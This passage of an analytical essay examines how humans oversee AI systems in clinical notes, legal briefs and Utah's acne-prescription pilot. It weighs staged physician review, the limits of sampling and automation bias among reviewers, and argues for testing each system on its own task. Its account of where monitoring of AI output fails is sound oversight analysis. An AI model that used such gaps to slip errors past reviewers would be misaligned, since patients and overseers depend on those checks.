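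A clinician is unusually well placed to do this check because she was in the room, so she may notice an omission that nobody could find by reading the note alone. Omissions made up most of the major errors in Asgari and colleagues' study. But her memory fades quickly. If she approves 25 notes at the end of the day, she will probably still notice a drug the patient never mentioned, but may no longer remember a symptom the software left out.

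### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has gone further and allowed an AI system, in stages, to act without a doctor's prior approval. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, a system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

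The 3/*n* rule gives the most that a run without errors could establish at each stage.

| Patients without a detected error | Error rate is probably below | If physicians notice only one error in three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |

(With 95% confidence, for one prescription per patient and independent errors.)

One hundred patients is a small sample for this purpose. A system that gets one prescription in 100 wrong has a 37% chance of making no errors in the first stage, and less than a 1% chance of reaching the 500th patient without one. The second stage is therefore far more informative, but in that stage the physician finds an error only after the patient has received the prescription.

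The last column of the table matters because doctors reviewing AI drafts can miss most of the errors in them, as a small simulation by Biro and colleagues showed. A physician who sees the system's choice before making her own may be inclined to agree with it. Utah could get better evidence if, for some patients, physicians prescribed before seeing the system's answer and then compared it with their own.

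The size of the weekly sample limits what it can detect. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 5%, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. If the rate rises only to 1%, she will probably see no errors in the first three weeks.

A run without errors also shows little about rare cases, as with the insurer's burst pipes. If one patient in 200 is pregnant, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients is.

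The pilot is still sensibly designed, mainly because Utah has limited how much harm a mistake can do. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Most bad choices would cause irritation or wasted weeks, and the patient can stop using the cream. The same 500 patients would be far too few to justify letting a system prescribe blood thinners. The insurer could limit harm in the same way by letting its model settle only claims below £500.

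### Three positions on acceptable error

The American appeals courts hold that a person must check every output that goes before a judge, and NHS England takes a similar view of clinical notes. The judges base this on cases in which lawyers filed AI drafts without proper checks. Those cases show that unchecked output does damage, but they can't show that checking is enough, because a court has no reason to write about a brief whose author checked it thoroughly and still missed something. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on his draft without finding errors that the judges later found. Relying on a human check alone assumes a level of attention that the experiments on reviewers don't support. A thorough check can also take as much work as doing the task by hand.

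Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known case for judging machines against human performance in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report on driverless cars. They modelled road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions and found that allowing cars only slightly safer than the average human driver would usually save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The same reasoning applies to documents. If clerks make material errors in 3% of claim summaries and a model does so in 2%, refusing to use the model until it reaches 0.1% keeps the error rate at 3% in the meantime.

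This argument is hard to rebut where someone has measured both rates, but people rarely have. Police record crashes whoever is driving, but hardly anyone counts the errors in ordinary professional paperwork. The few direct comparisons don't all favour the model. GPT-4 Turbo made more errors than doctors in discharge summaries, while AI products scored higher than lawyers on legal research questions. Because every copy of a model can misread something in the same way, the comparison should cover the worst month as well as the average one.

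Utah's regulators are acting on a third position, that permission should depend on how well a particular system performs a particular task. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar argument, that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does unsupervised. The evidence for testing each system separately is strong. The Westlaw and Lexis tools erred in opposite directions on state unemployment laws, so a lawyer who knew only how "legal AI" performs in general would not know which error to expect.

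Task-specific tests are usually small, and a new version of the model can make them obsolete. Someone also has to decide what result is good enough, and a vendor that writes the test, sets the pass mark and reports the result has a strong incentive to favor itself at each step. In Utah, the state approved the terms of the pilot and doctors check the results, but under Article 15 the developer initially makes most of these choices.
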